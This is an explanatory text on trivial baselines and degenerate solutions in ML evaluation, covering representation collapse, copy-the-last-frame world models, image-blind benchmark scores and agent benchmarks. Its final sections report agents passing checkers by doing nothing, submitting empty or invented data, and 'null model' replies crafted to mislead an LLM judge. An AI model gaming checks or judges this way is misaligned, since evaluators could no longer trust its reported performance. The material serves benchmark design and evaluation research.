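Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.18.

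Effective rank ignores overall scale, so it can miss a collapse in which all embeddings shrink toward their mean. The table compares the mean-centered, four-dimensional embeddings of four encoders.

| Embeddings | Standard deviation per dimension | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | undefined |
| Constant plus tiny independent noise | 0.001 | 4 |
| All four dimensions equal, at +0.5 or −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
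| Four independent dimensions, each +0.5 or −0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

Only the last encoder passes both checks. If the mean were not subtracted, the noisy constant would have an effective rank near 1, because the mean would dominate the singular values. *Atom-JEPA*, a 2026 model of molecules and materials, treats a fall in effective rank towards 1 as a sign of collapse in this sense. Training rarely produces an exactly constant encoder, so *SADL* (2026) reports effective rank, scale, average similarity between embeddings, and prediction error.

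A linear probe tests whether the embeddings contain useful information. The evaluator freezes the encoder, trains a linear model to predict a known label from its embeddings and scores that model on held-out cases. The score should be compared with a trivial baseline, such as always predicting the majority class. Dizayee's collapsed encoders still reached 16% to 23% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%, because slight differences between embeddings remained. Timing also matters, because runs just above the collapse threshold looked the same as collapsing ones for the first 35 to 50 epochs (passes through the data) before they started to learn.

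Radha and Goktas count an encoder as collapsed if its probe has an R² below 0.05 or its effective rank is below 2. In their tests of small world models, one baseline failed mainly on rank and another failed on the probe despite a reasonable rank. *IConE* (2026) notes that a collapsed representation might do well on one probe while carrying little other information.

### A collapse that probes and rank missed

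*When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (Rabby and Auer, 2026) describes a model that passed both checks but was useless for its intended purpose. Rabby and Auer divided 57,903 scientific articles into claims, methods, results, evidence and implications. The model had to predict the embedding of one hidden part of an article from the other parts. A linear probe predicted the article's field with an accuracy of 0.871, although the most common field covered less than 5% of articles. The effective rank was 18 to 47 out of 128.

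Rabby and Auer then used each prediction to search for the correct hidden part among the hidden parts of all 57,903 articles. They scored the search in bits, the average reduction in log₂ of the correct item's rank compared with random ordering. A perfect search would score 14.38 bits. The model scored 0.00, and a permutation test gave a p-value of 0.98.

Two simple baselines showed that the task was possible. Averaging the text features of the article's visible parts, with no training, recovered 14.28 bits, and a standard keyword search recovered 14.34 bits.

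The model had found a solution that is constant within each category of article part. During training, it had to predict a missing part from one of three categories, and its input showed which category was missing. If the target encoder gives all methods one vector, all results another, and so on, the predictor can output the right vector without reading the article, and the loss is zero. Rabby and Auer prove that this solution is a global optimum, although other optima with the same loss preserve the differences between articles. In the trained embeddings, the category accounted for 99.61% of the variance and the article for 0.39%.

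The healthy rank was measured on the encoder's embeddings, but the search used the predictor's output. The predictions had an effective rank of only 1.9, so the vectors for 4,000 different queries were almost identical. Measuring the rank of the predictions as well would have exposed the problem.

Adding variance regularisation to the targets, a standard way to prevent collapse, left the score at zero. Contrast with other items in the batch, another standard method, also left it at zero, presumably because the model could tell many of those items apart by category alone. Changing the objective so that predicting the category no longer helped recovered 14.377 bits. Restoring only the old regression loss reduced the score to 0.307 bits.

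Even the repaired score is little evidence of scientific reasoning, which was the purpose of the project. The untrained average already came close to the maximum, and across ten trained configurations the search score was not reliably related to a separate reasoning probe. The rank was also low at the start, so it is unclear whether training destroyed the information about individual articles or never built it up.

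### Copying the last observation in world models

World models predict an environment's next state from past observations and an action, often so that a robot or other agent can plan. Copying the last observation can score well on this task. Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman (2026), in *Persistence Floors*, noticed this in their own navigation model, which explained 97.94% of the variance in the next embedding, while copying the previous embedding explained 99.62%. The model's squared error was 5.4 times that of copying.

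Two other checkpoints of that model show how misleading the raw score can be. One had an R² of 0.869 and easily beat copying, which scored 0.279. The other had a higher R² of 0.938 but did worse than copying, which scored 0.989.

Surazhsky and colleagues use the term "persistence floor" for the score from copying. They measure a model by its lift, which is its skill score with persistence as the baseline, so copying has a lift of 0.

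The navigation code is unreleased, so their November 2026 paper uses four public models: DINO-WM, Meta's retrained version of it, JEPA-WM and LeWM. They tested the first three on three simulated tasks with four ways of scoring the predictions, and LeWM on one task with two, for a total of 38 settings. The copying baseline had an R² above 0.5 in 28 of them.

The trained models did better than copying whenever the target was the image embedding. DINO-WM's lift ranged from 0.74 to 0.94 on these targets. The high floors mean that an R² of 0.95 would be weak evidence against degeneracy, but they do not show that the models are degenerate.

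### Why lift does not depend on normalisation

DINO-WM divides each image into 196 patches and describes each patch with hundreds of numbers, called channels. An evaluator can average over the patches before scoring ("pooled"), or keep them separate and calculate the variance in one of two ways. The table gives results for a maze task, with an untrained predictor for comparison.

| Scoring method | Trained R² | Copying R² | Trained lift | Untrained R² | Untrained lift |
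|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.888 | −0.331 | 0.92 | −118.9 | −89.1 |
| Per patch | 0.997 | 0.947 | 0.94 | −0.57 | −28.4 |
| Per dimension | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.94 | 0.54 | −28.4 |

The last two rows use the same predictions and errors. The "per patch" variance includes fixed differences between parts of the image, and the "per dimension" variance includes fixed differences between channels. Copying reproduces both kinds of difference without predicting any change, so a larger variance raises its R². Even the untrained predictor has an R² above 0.5 per dimension, though its squared error is 29 times that of copying. Always predicting each channel's average value would score about 0.71.

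Lift avoids the problem. Let A be the model's squared error, B the squared error of copying and S the variance. The model's R² is 1 − A/S, the floor is 1 − B/S and a perfect score is 1, so

lift = [(1 − A/S) − (1 − B/S)]/[1 − (1 − B/S)] = (B − A)/B = 1 − A/B.

The variance S cancels, and A/B stays the same if a scoring method also multiplies both errors by the same constant. Pooling changes the errors, so its lift can differ. Evaluators still have to decide which errors matter.

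One trained model, JEPA-WM, did score below the copying baseline. On a task called Wall, it predicted an embedding of the agent's own position and motion with an R² of 0.956, while copying scored 0.979, giving JEPA-WM a lift of −1.12. Surazhsky and colleagues don't know why, and they don't rule out a fault in their test set-up, because Meta's other model also did badly on Wall.

### Published baselines that lose to copying

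The paper that introduced DINO-WM compared DINO-WM's predicted images with those of four other methods. One metric was LPIPS, which measures how different two images look (lower is better). Surazhsky and colleagues reproduced the evaluation and added a baseline that uses the previous frame as its prediction.

| Method | PushT, LPIPS | PushT, lift | Wall, LPIPS | Wall, lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
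| DINO-WM | 0.007 | 0.80 | 0.0016 | 0.93 |
| Copy of previous frame | 0.0352 | 0 | 0.0236 | 0 |
| DINO CLS | 0.039 | −0.11 | 0.004 | 0.83 |
| R3M | 0.045 | −0.28 | 0.008 | 0.66 |
| AVDC | 0.046 | −0.31 | 0.030 | −0.27 |
| ResNet | 0.063 | −0.79 | 0.002 | 0.92 |

On PushT, a block-pushing task, all four competitors did worse than copying. DINO-WM still ranks first, but beating these competitors on PushT is less impressive than it looks in the original table. A version of DINO-WM trained on only 200 examples of the task also did worse than copying.

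Surazhsky and colleagues had made predictions only about DINO-WM's own scores and found this pattern afterward. Each published number seems to come from a single batch of test data, and noise could explain DINO CLS's narrow loss. AVDC's developers used different code, so its scores may not be comparable. The copied frame is also a sharp original, while the other methods must turn an embedding back into an image, which can add errors even when the prediction is good. The test covers only predictions one step ahead from real observations. Copying gets worse over longer periods, so the ranking might change.

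Few papers give readers enough information to notice such problems. Surazhsky and colleagues checked 20 recent world-model papers, 14 of which reported prediction accuracy. Of those 14, eleven gave no trivial baseline, two acknowledged that their numbers were hard to interpret, and one measured a persistence baseline. The survey could have missed baselines in code or supplementary files, and it does not show that any of the papers' conclusions are wrong.

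Lift can rise without the model learning anything about the environment. For example, an encoder could include a step counter in its embedding. Copying would get the counter wrong because it changes at every step, but the model could easily predict it. When the floor is close to 1, small changes in the model's error also change lift a lot, so lift needs a confidence interval. Surazhsky and colleagues suggest the mixture of persistence and the mean as a stricter baseline.

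### Why anti-collapse terms do not prevent copying

The variance and covariance terms apply to the encoder's output. A predictor that returns its latest input embedding unchanged does not make that output less varied, so these terms do not penalize it. Its predictions also have nearly the same standard deviation and effective rank as real embeddings, so checking their rank cannot reveal copying, though it would have exposed the Graph-JEPA failure.

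The prediction loss is little help in detecting this either. If successive embeddings have a correlation of 0.99, copying the previous one has a squared error of only 2% of the variance. The encoder can reduce this error further by representing things that never change during an episode, such as the layout of a maze. Embeddings would still differ between mazes, which satisfies the variance term, but copying would be almost perfect. The floor would then be close to 1 and no predictor could improve on it much, so evaluators also need to check that the embedding includes the things that move.

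### When control fails but the representation does not

World models can also fail in a way that comparing predictions cannot detect. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, trained a model on 872 human-piloted episodes of LunarLander, a simple landing game. A planner used the model to predict the results of many action sequences and chose the most promising. In five of eight runs with the same code and data but different random seeds, the planner's score in the real game rose and then collapsed, while validation loss kept improving. None of the eight runs on another task, Reacher, collapsed.

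Results varied with the type of graphics card as well as the seed. One seed collapsed on one type of card, falling from a peak of 99 points to an average of −32 at the end, but did not collapse on another.

Smolyanskiy and Shock tried to predict these failures without playing the game. They screened 108 summaries of the model's behaviour, and none passed a permutation test that corrected for the number of candidates. The best summary had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the planner's results, but the correlation was almost zero in 12 new runs. The first version of their paper, from July 2026, reported that one measure could predict collapse, but they withdrew that claim in October after testing more runs.

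This failure is different from a constant representation. The LunarLander model has to reconstruct measured quantities such as the lander's position and speed, so a constant encoder would have a high loss. The collapsed runs still predicted the recorded data well, but the planner failed when it used the model over hundreds of steps. The cause is unknown. The model predicted a penalty of only 7 to 10 points for imagined crashes instead of 100, but healthy runs also greatly underestimated the penalty.

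The practical remedy is to play some real episodes with each candidate model. Episode scores had a standard deviation of about 80 to 120 points, so the average of 20 episodes has a standard error of roughly 18 to 27 points. That is too noisy to distinguish two good models, but precise enough to detect a drop of 131 points.

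## Checking whether the output depends on the input

A collapsed model gives nearly the same answer to every input, so the quickest way to find one is to count its answers. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, did this with a sentiment classifier based on BERT, a small language model. They had trained it on film reviews and then on two kinds of behavioural test. In one kind, the prediction must stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes, such as a person's religion. In the other, an edit must not push the prediction in a given direction; adding "I used to think" to a sentence, for example, must not make the model more confident. A model that always gives the same answer passes both kinds. After this training, the model called 95.18% of film reviews negative, although the true share was 47.25%.

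On a separate set of test sentences with known labels, the same model labeled only 0.29% negative, although 43.42% were negative. It had apparently learned one answer for film reviews and the opposite for test sentences. In an equal mixture of the two datasets, it would label about 48% of cases negative and the true share would be 45%, so counting answers over the mixture would not reveal the problem. Evaluators should therefore count answers separately for each data source.

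When answers are free text, someone has to read them. Some reading-comprehension models in the same study answered ordinary questions with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing, yet scored almost perfectly on labelled test cases. Five of the eight training methods reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 84.6% to below 4%. Accuracy stayed above 78% when Luz de Araujo and Roth kept ordinary examples in the second stage of training.

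### Blanking or shuffling the inputs

Random answers can occur in the same proportions as the correct ones, so a plausible mix of answers doesn't show that a model uses its inputs. A stronger check is to give each case another case's input, keep the targets in place and measure the loss again. If the loss stays the same, the model's predictions have no useful relationship to its inputs.

The cue in the earlier example gives the right sign of a +1 or −1 outcome 90% of the time. A model that multiplies the cue by 0.8 has a squared error of 0.36. Shuffling the cues raises the error to 0.8² + 1 = 1.64, and setting every cue to zero instead raises it to 1. A model that always predicts 0 has an error of 1 in all three conditions.

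For squared error, the expected rise from shuffling is twice the covariance between predictions and targets, which here is 2 × 0.64 = 1.28. A model whose outputs vary but are unrelated to the targets therefore shows no rise either. To separate this case from collapse, evaluators can measure how much the outputs change. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) defines such a measure for models that answer questions about images. It pairs one question with two different images and averages the divergence between the model's two sets of answer probabilities. The average is zero only if the image never affects the answer.

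A blanked input, such as a row of zeros or a grey rectangle, may be unlike anything in the training data, so the loss can rise just because the model handles unfamiliar inputs badly. Shuffling keeps each input realistic but can create unrealistic combinations, such as a question about a fracture paired with a photograph of a street. Shuffling only among similar cases reduces this problem.

### Retraining without the input

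In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Andrej Karpathy (2019) recommends training a second network with all inputs set to zero. If the network with real inputs doesn't do better, it has learned nothing from them. He also suggests setting the output bias so that an untrained network predicts the base rate. If 10% of cases are positive, the loss then starts at 0.325 nats, the lowest loss a constant prediction can achieve. If the held-out loss falls below that, the network is using its inputs.

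Blanking an input at test time shows whether a trained model relies on it. Retraining without the input can give the opposite result, because it shows how well a model of that type could predict from the remaining inputs. Suppose a dataset records each patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a model averages the two. Blanking the Fahrenheit column would ruin its predictions, but a model retrained without that column would be just as accurate.

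Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, combined the two methods. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model for 100 steps with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to geometry questions. Some copies trained with the real diagrams, and others with a grey canvas or no image. The table shows the gain in accuracy over the original model, which scored 0.175 with the diagrams and 0.068 without them.

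| Trained with | Gain, tested with diagrams | Gain, tested without |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagrams | +0.238 | +0.036 |
| Grey canvas | +0.125 | +0.032 |
| No image | +0.137 | +0.044 |

Copies of the model trained without diagrams made more than half the gain of the copy trained with them. With 7 billion parameters, training on grey canvases recovered 78% of the gain. Removing the diagrams at test time wiped out most of the gain, but that does not by itself show that training had taught the model to read diagrams.

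Ye and colleagues then built a task in which the reward does depend on seeing the image. The model receives a plot of labelled points and answers questions such as "what is the x-coordinate of the lowest point?" A 7-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 0.425 before this training. Thirty steps on real plots brought it to 0.740, and 100 steps brought it to 0.875. Training on grey canvases for 30 steps produced almost none of the 30-step gain, and replacing the test images with grey ones reduced accuracy to zero.

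### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the comparison with a blind model a formal definition. Choose a family V of models, such as all logistic regressions or all networks of one architecture. Each model f gives a probability for the target Y, either from the input X or from a null input ∅ that contains no information. Then

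usable information = min over V of E[−log f[∅](Y)] − min over V of E[−log f[X](Y)].

Usable information is the lowest expected log loss without the input minus the lowest expected log loss with it. (Strictly, each minimum is an infimum, because the family may not contain a model that reaches it.) Xu and colleagues require that any model in the family can be replaced by one that ignores its input and always gives the same probabilities. Most networks can be made to ignore their input by setting some weights to zero. The requirement guarantees that usable information is never negative.

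In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with 100 positives, a feature flags 100 cases, of which 55 are positive. The other 900 cases include 45 positives. Without the feature, the best forecast is always 10%, which has a log loss of 0.469 bits (0.325 nats). With the feature, the best forecasts are 55% for flagged cases and 5% for the rest, and the loss is 0.1 × 0.993 + 0.9 × 0.286 = 0.357 bits. The feature therefore provides 0.112 bits of usable information per case. Dividing this by 0.469 gives 0.24, the log-loss skill score against the base rate. Similarly, for linear regression with squared error, usable information is R² times the variance of the target.

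How much usable information an input contains depends on the model family. Suppose the target is "yes" when two fair coin flips differ. Logistic regression on the two flips can do no better than predicting a 50% probability every time, so it extracts no information, while a small network can extract the full 1 bit. With an added column that records whether the flips differ, logistic regression can extract 1 bit too. Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure, is 1 bit with or without that column because it puts no limit on computation. So even when the data contain a signal, an estimate of usable information may be zero because the model family is too weak or because training failed to find the best model in it.

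*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) estimates usable information by fine-tuning one copy of a language model on the real texts and another on empty strings, then taking the difference between their held-out losses. It also scores each case by dividing the first model's probability for the correct label by the second's and taking the logarithm. In the example, a flagged positive scores log₂(0.55/0.10) = 2.46 bits. An unflagged positive scores log₂(0.05/0.10) = −1 bit, because the feature pointed to the wrong label. Some of the lowest-scoring cases in the datasets studied were mislabeled.

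Measuring usable information can also show which part of an input matters. In a popular dataset for detecting hate speech, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information BERT could use. A classifier could therefore do well on that dataset while missing subtler abuse.

### Datasets that models can pass without the input

If a blind model scores well on a test, the test may be flawed. An early example comes from natural language inference, where a system reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers that never saw the premise, an approach they called "a degenerate solution". On SNLI, a widely used dataset, their classifier was 69.0% accurate,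 compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The approach beat that baseline on six of ten datasets, and on one of those six it also beat the best published system.

The cause is often how people write the examples. The SNLI dataset's crowd workers saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) explains that they often wrote true hypotheses by dropping details from the premise, such as a person's gender, and neutral ones by adding a purpose. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) finds such patterns in datasets written by language models too.

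Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness when the wrong options differ in style from the right one. Poliak and colleagues cite a 2017 system that set a record at choosing the right ending for a short story by comparing the writing style of the two endings, without using the story itself. Language models can also do well from the answer options alone. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish vision-language benchmark, therefore tests models once without the image and once without the question.

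### Image benchmarks without the images

Blind accuracy includes lucky guesses, so it needs a correction before one can compare benchmarks. Ye and colleagues use

blind retention = (accuracy without image − chance)/(accuracy with image − chance).

For a 3-billion-parameter model, the uncorrected ratio of the two accuracies is 0.83 on the benchmark BLINK and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. After the correction, retention is 0.27 on BLINK and 0.66 on MathVerse, so the image matters much more on BLINK.

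In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and reported that four leading models of late 2025 kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The table applies the chance correction to the results for two of these models, assuming four options per question on MMMU-Pro and five on the two medical and biological benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without | Blind retention |
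|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.25 |

These figures are less dramatic than the headline. Even before the correction, Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47% to 55% of its accuracy on these three benchmarks. The figures still show a serious problem with the benchmarks, particularly MMMU-Pro, whose designers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer.

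The wording of the prompt also affects blind scores. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks than when they didn't mention the missing image. A blind test that asks for a guess may therefore underestimate how well models can score without images.

Newer benchmarks vary widely in how much accuracy drops without the visual input. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models averaged 35.5% with images and 21.0% without, and they noted the missing image in only 9.2% of their answers without one. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy on *HumanVQA* (2026) falls from 88.4% to 54.3%. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra falls from 53.6% to 6.6% on questions about what a picture or video implies. These questions have no answer options, which makes guessing much harder, and the model answered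 only 4 of the 522 correctly on all three attempts without the picture or video. Averages can also hide differences within a benchmark. Across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues tested, from chest X-rays to street signs, images added between 1 and 77 percentage points of accuracy.

### Prior knowledge or patterns in the test

A model can answer questions without the visual input because it knows facts about the world or because the test has a pattern. Brown, Yang and colleagues separate the two in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025). They split a test into five parts, train a text-only model on four and score it on the fifth, rotating the parts until they have scored every question. They then compare the result with the same model's score before training.

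On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from video, training raised the blind score from 24.7 to 42.7. The model could learn, for example, that the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2. On MMMU, which tests academic knowledge, training made almost no difference, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions blind, probably by using knowledge it already had. A blind test without training can miss learnable patterns altogether. The same text-only model scored about 25% on both MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions before training, but training added 5 points on MMStar and 14 on VSI-Bench.

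Such patterns can be enough for a high score on ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the benchmark's public questions, and it outscored leading multimodal models and radiologists on held-out questions without seeing any X-rays. The comparison is only weak evidence about how well the other models interpret X-rays, because the text-only model had the advantage of training on about 573,000 questions from the same benchmark.

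Deleting every question that some model answers correctly without the image also deletes questions that were only guessed correctly. If three models guess independently on five-option questions, at least one of them is right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of questions, even when every question requires the image. Asadi and colleagues used this kind of filter with three models and removed 77% of MicroVQA. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter probably caused part of this drop, because it had removed every question that GPT-5.1 answered correctly without images.

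Comparing with random deletion helps to avoid this mistake. Brown and colleagues used rules that target predictable answers to remove 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. This widened the gap between a model's scores with and without video from 12.4 to 16.7 points, for a model fine-tuned on similar questions. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points.

### What a high blind score says about a model

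A high blind score means that a benchmark can't establish whether a model uses the missing input, but a particular model may still use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained one classifier on SNLI's hypotheses alone and another on the full pairs, with accuracies of 0.70 and 0.91. They then edited the premises of 300 SNLI examples to change the correct label, leaving the hypotheses as they were. A model that ignored premises would have kept its old answers. The full model gave the new correct label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to "follows from the premise".

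The model used the premise, but it handled some kinds of change better than others. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extends the test to more tasks and finds that some models trained on full inputs still rely on shortcuts in part of the input, so each model has to be tested individually.

A low blind score also has limits, because the shortcut may be in the image. For example, testing an X-ray classifier on a grey canvas can't show that it relies on a hospital's marker. Ye and colleagues use a better design, which pairs the same question with two images that differ in one fact, so that the correct answers differ. The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so a model that ignores the image and always gives the same answer to the same question scores zero.

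The training loss may also fail to show whether a model uses the image. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the best model without the image has a higher log loss than the best model with it, by exactly the amount of information about the answer that the image adds to the question. If most questions are easy to answer from the text, this difference is small and training only weakly favours models that use the image.

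### Control tasks and random networks

Researchers who study the inside of a network also need blind baselines. A probe trained on a network's internal vectors can score well because the probe itself has learned the task. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. If the real task is to predict each word's part of speech, the control task assigns each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its label.

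A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a linear probe scores 94% on parts of speech and 70% on random labels, while a larger probe scores 95% and 90%. The larger probe's selectivity is 5 points, compared with 24 for the linear probe, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the network.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a network can store information in a form too complicated for a simple probe to use. The type of probe therefore matters, and a failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is absent.

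Selectivity doesn't show whether the information comes from training. To check this, researchers run the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, as in the earlier test of the forecasting network Timer. Even a random network passes on much of its input, so a probe can often recover simple properties such as which word is present. The same control works for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly influenced a decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights and found that some methods still produced similar maps, so those maps could not have explained what the network had learned.

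The same problem affects sparse autoencoders. They rewrite a network's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and researchers or language models then try to describe what each feature represents. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The resulting features got automated interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained language models.

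Korznikov and colleagues (2026) instead randomised part of the autoencoder, for example by fixing its feature directions at random values. These versions nearly matched fully trained autoencoders on interpretability, probing with a few features, and editing the model's behaviour. A high interpretability score is therefore evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found something real in a trained network only if it clearly exceeds the scores from both a random network and a partly random autoencoder. The two results do not prove, however, that sparse autoencoders find nothing real in a trained network.

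## Capability benchmarks that trivial agents can pass

A blind baseline is a model that sees only part of the input. For agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps, an even simpler baseline is an agent that does nothing. This agent scores surprisingly well on some benchmarks.

An agent benchmark gives the agent a task, such as changing a flight booking, and an environment, such as a copy of an airline's database with tools for searching and editing it. When the agent stops, a checker compares the outcome with what the designers expected. The outcome may be the final state of the database, a written answer or a file. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, count the task description, the tools and the environment's starting state as part of the agent's input, so a mistake in any of them can distort the score.

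A trivial agent can gain credit in several ways.

| What the checker accepts | Trivial agent that passes |
|---|---|
| An end state equal to the starting state | One that does nothing |
| Any reply that contains a short string | One that guesses, or outputs everything it can find |
| An empty submission | One that submits an empty file |
| Whatever a language-model judge prefers | One that gives every question the same reply |

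### Tasks where the right action is no action

In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a retailer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. The airline set has only 50 tasks, so the difference amounts to one or two tasks.

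One of these tasks works as follows:

1. A customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund.
2. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable, and refuse.
3. A correct refusal changes nothing in the database, so the expected final database is identical to the starting one.
4. On some tasks the checker also looks for required text in the agent's replies, but this task has none.
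5. An agent that stops immediately leaves the database unchanged and passes.

The checker cannot distinguish a correct refusal of an impossible request from no response. An agent that falsely promised the customer a refund would also pass, as long as it did not edit the database. Impossible requests are still worth including because a real airline needs an agent that can refuse them.

The do-nothing agent looks even better on measures of reliability. τ-bench reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task has a pass^4 of 0.6⁴, or 13%. The do-nothing agent gets the same result every time, so its pass^k on the airline tasks is 38% for any k.

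A later test confirmed the retail problem. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, gave τ-bench's official scoring function an empty run, which it passed on 5 of the 115 retail tasks (4.3%). The earlier figure of 6% corresponds to about seven tasks. This small difference might come from a revision of the benchmark or a slightly different test.

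The scoring function otherwise worked well. A recorded successful run scored 1, and the same run scored 0 after Zhang and colleagues corrupted one database entry. A checker can therefore detect wrong actions reliably and still pass an agent that does nothing, if the task requires no action.

### Answers that are too easy to match

Some τ-bench tasks require a particular string in the agent's replies. If the string is "4", a reply that mentions a $40 fee contains it. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that simply output all the data, and it passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Matching strings accounted for 2 percentage points of the airline result and 3.6 of the retail result, and the rest came from tasks that need no action.

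Constant answers can also pass tests of code. In KernelBench, agents write fast code for graphics cards, and the benchmark compares its output with a reference program's on random inputs. One of the functions is mean(softmax(x)). Softmax turns n numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. Another is relu(x − 2), which returns zero for every input up to 2, so a program that always returns zero passes if the random inputs never exceed 2.

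### Empty and invented submissions

The checker may also give credit when there is no work to grade. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a WildClawBench task in which an agent had to summarise a book chapter. The agent read the chapter, stopped without writing anything, and received full marks. The benchmark's validity check had marked the submission as invalid, but the scoring code did not use that result. When Shao and colleagues rescored the case with validity as a requirement, the score fell from 1 to 0. This case comes from a set of runs chosen because they looked suspicious, so it does not show how often the problem occurs.

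Zhang and colleagues found a more general version of this problem in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. An agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service, removes duplicates and submits the result with a log of its work. The original scorer graded the format of the submission, the log, and whether the records matched the agent's own description of them, but it never compared the records with the true ones. The table compares the original scorer's results with F1 computed against the true records.

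| Submission | Original score | F1 against true records |
|---|---|---|
| No records, tidy log | 0.648 | 0 |
| Invented records, tidy log | 0.987 | 0 |
| Correct records, tidy log | 0.987 | 1 |

An evaluator who tried only the empty submission would have seen that it scored high but still left some room for agents' scores to differ. The invented records show that the scorer could not detect wrong data at all.

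Fixing the scorer would not have been enough. On the public leaderboard, Claude and Kimi each scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools, did most of the task itself. It retried failed downloads, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the file. In a test on one task, seven models using this scaffold submitted identical files, each with an F1 of 1. When the models had to do these steps themselves, four still had an F1 of 1, GPT-4o had 0.4 and the other two had 0.

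A benchmark can need both kinds of baseline, because the empty and invented submissions revealed the fault in the scorer, while finding the fault in the scaffold took the script.

### Constant replies to a language-model judge

Open-ended instructions have no single correct answer, so many benchmarks use a language model as a judge. In AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares a model's reply to each of 805 instructions with a reference model's reply and picks the better one. The benchmark then adjusts the model's win rate for the judge's preference for long replies.

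In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "null models" that returned the same irrelevant text to every instruction. Their best one had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, about the same as the leading model's 82.6, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. A GPT-4 model from 2023 judged the responses on all three benchmarks.

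Zheng and colleagues designed these texts to mislead the judge. Constant replies that merely contained self-praise or a request for a high rating had win rates below 1%, so a benchmark maker who tried only a few plain constants would have found nothing wrong. Low scores for such constants rule out an accidental floor, but the benchmark may still be open to deliberate attack.

Evaluators have since added checks on their judges. In their 2025 checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark makers for evidence that a judge is accurate, consistent and resistant to manipulation. Shao and colleagues require their judge to cite specific records from a run, and a program rejects citations of records that do not exist. On 53 runs that people had labelled, 94% of the judge's flags for unearned credit were correct, and it detected 76% of the cases.

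*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) uses a second judge to challenge the first, and a different model to settle disagreements. This changed 7.9% of the verdicts. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand, with three possible labels, and agreed on 31. The judges' verdicts matched all 31 agreed labels, but with so few cases their error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 9%. On the simpler question of whether an agent had earned its pass, the researchers agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.25, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement.

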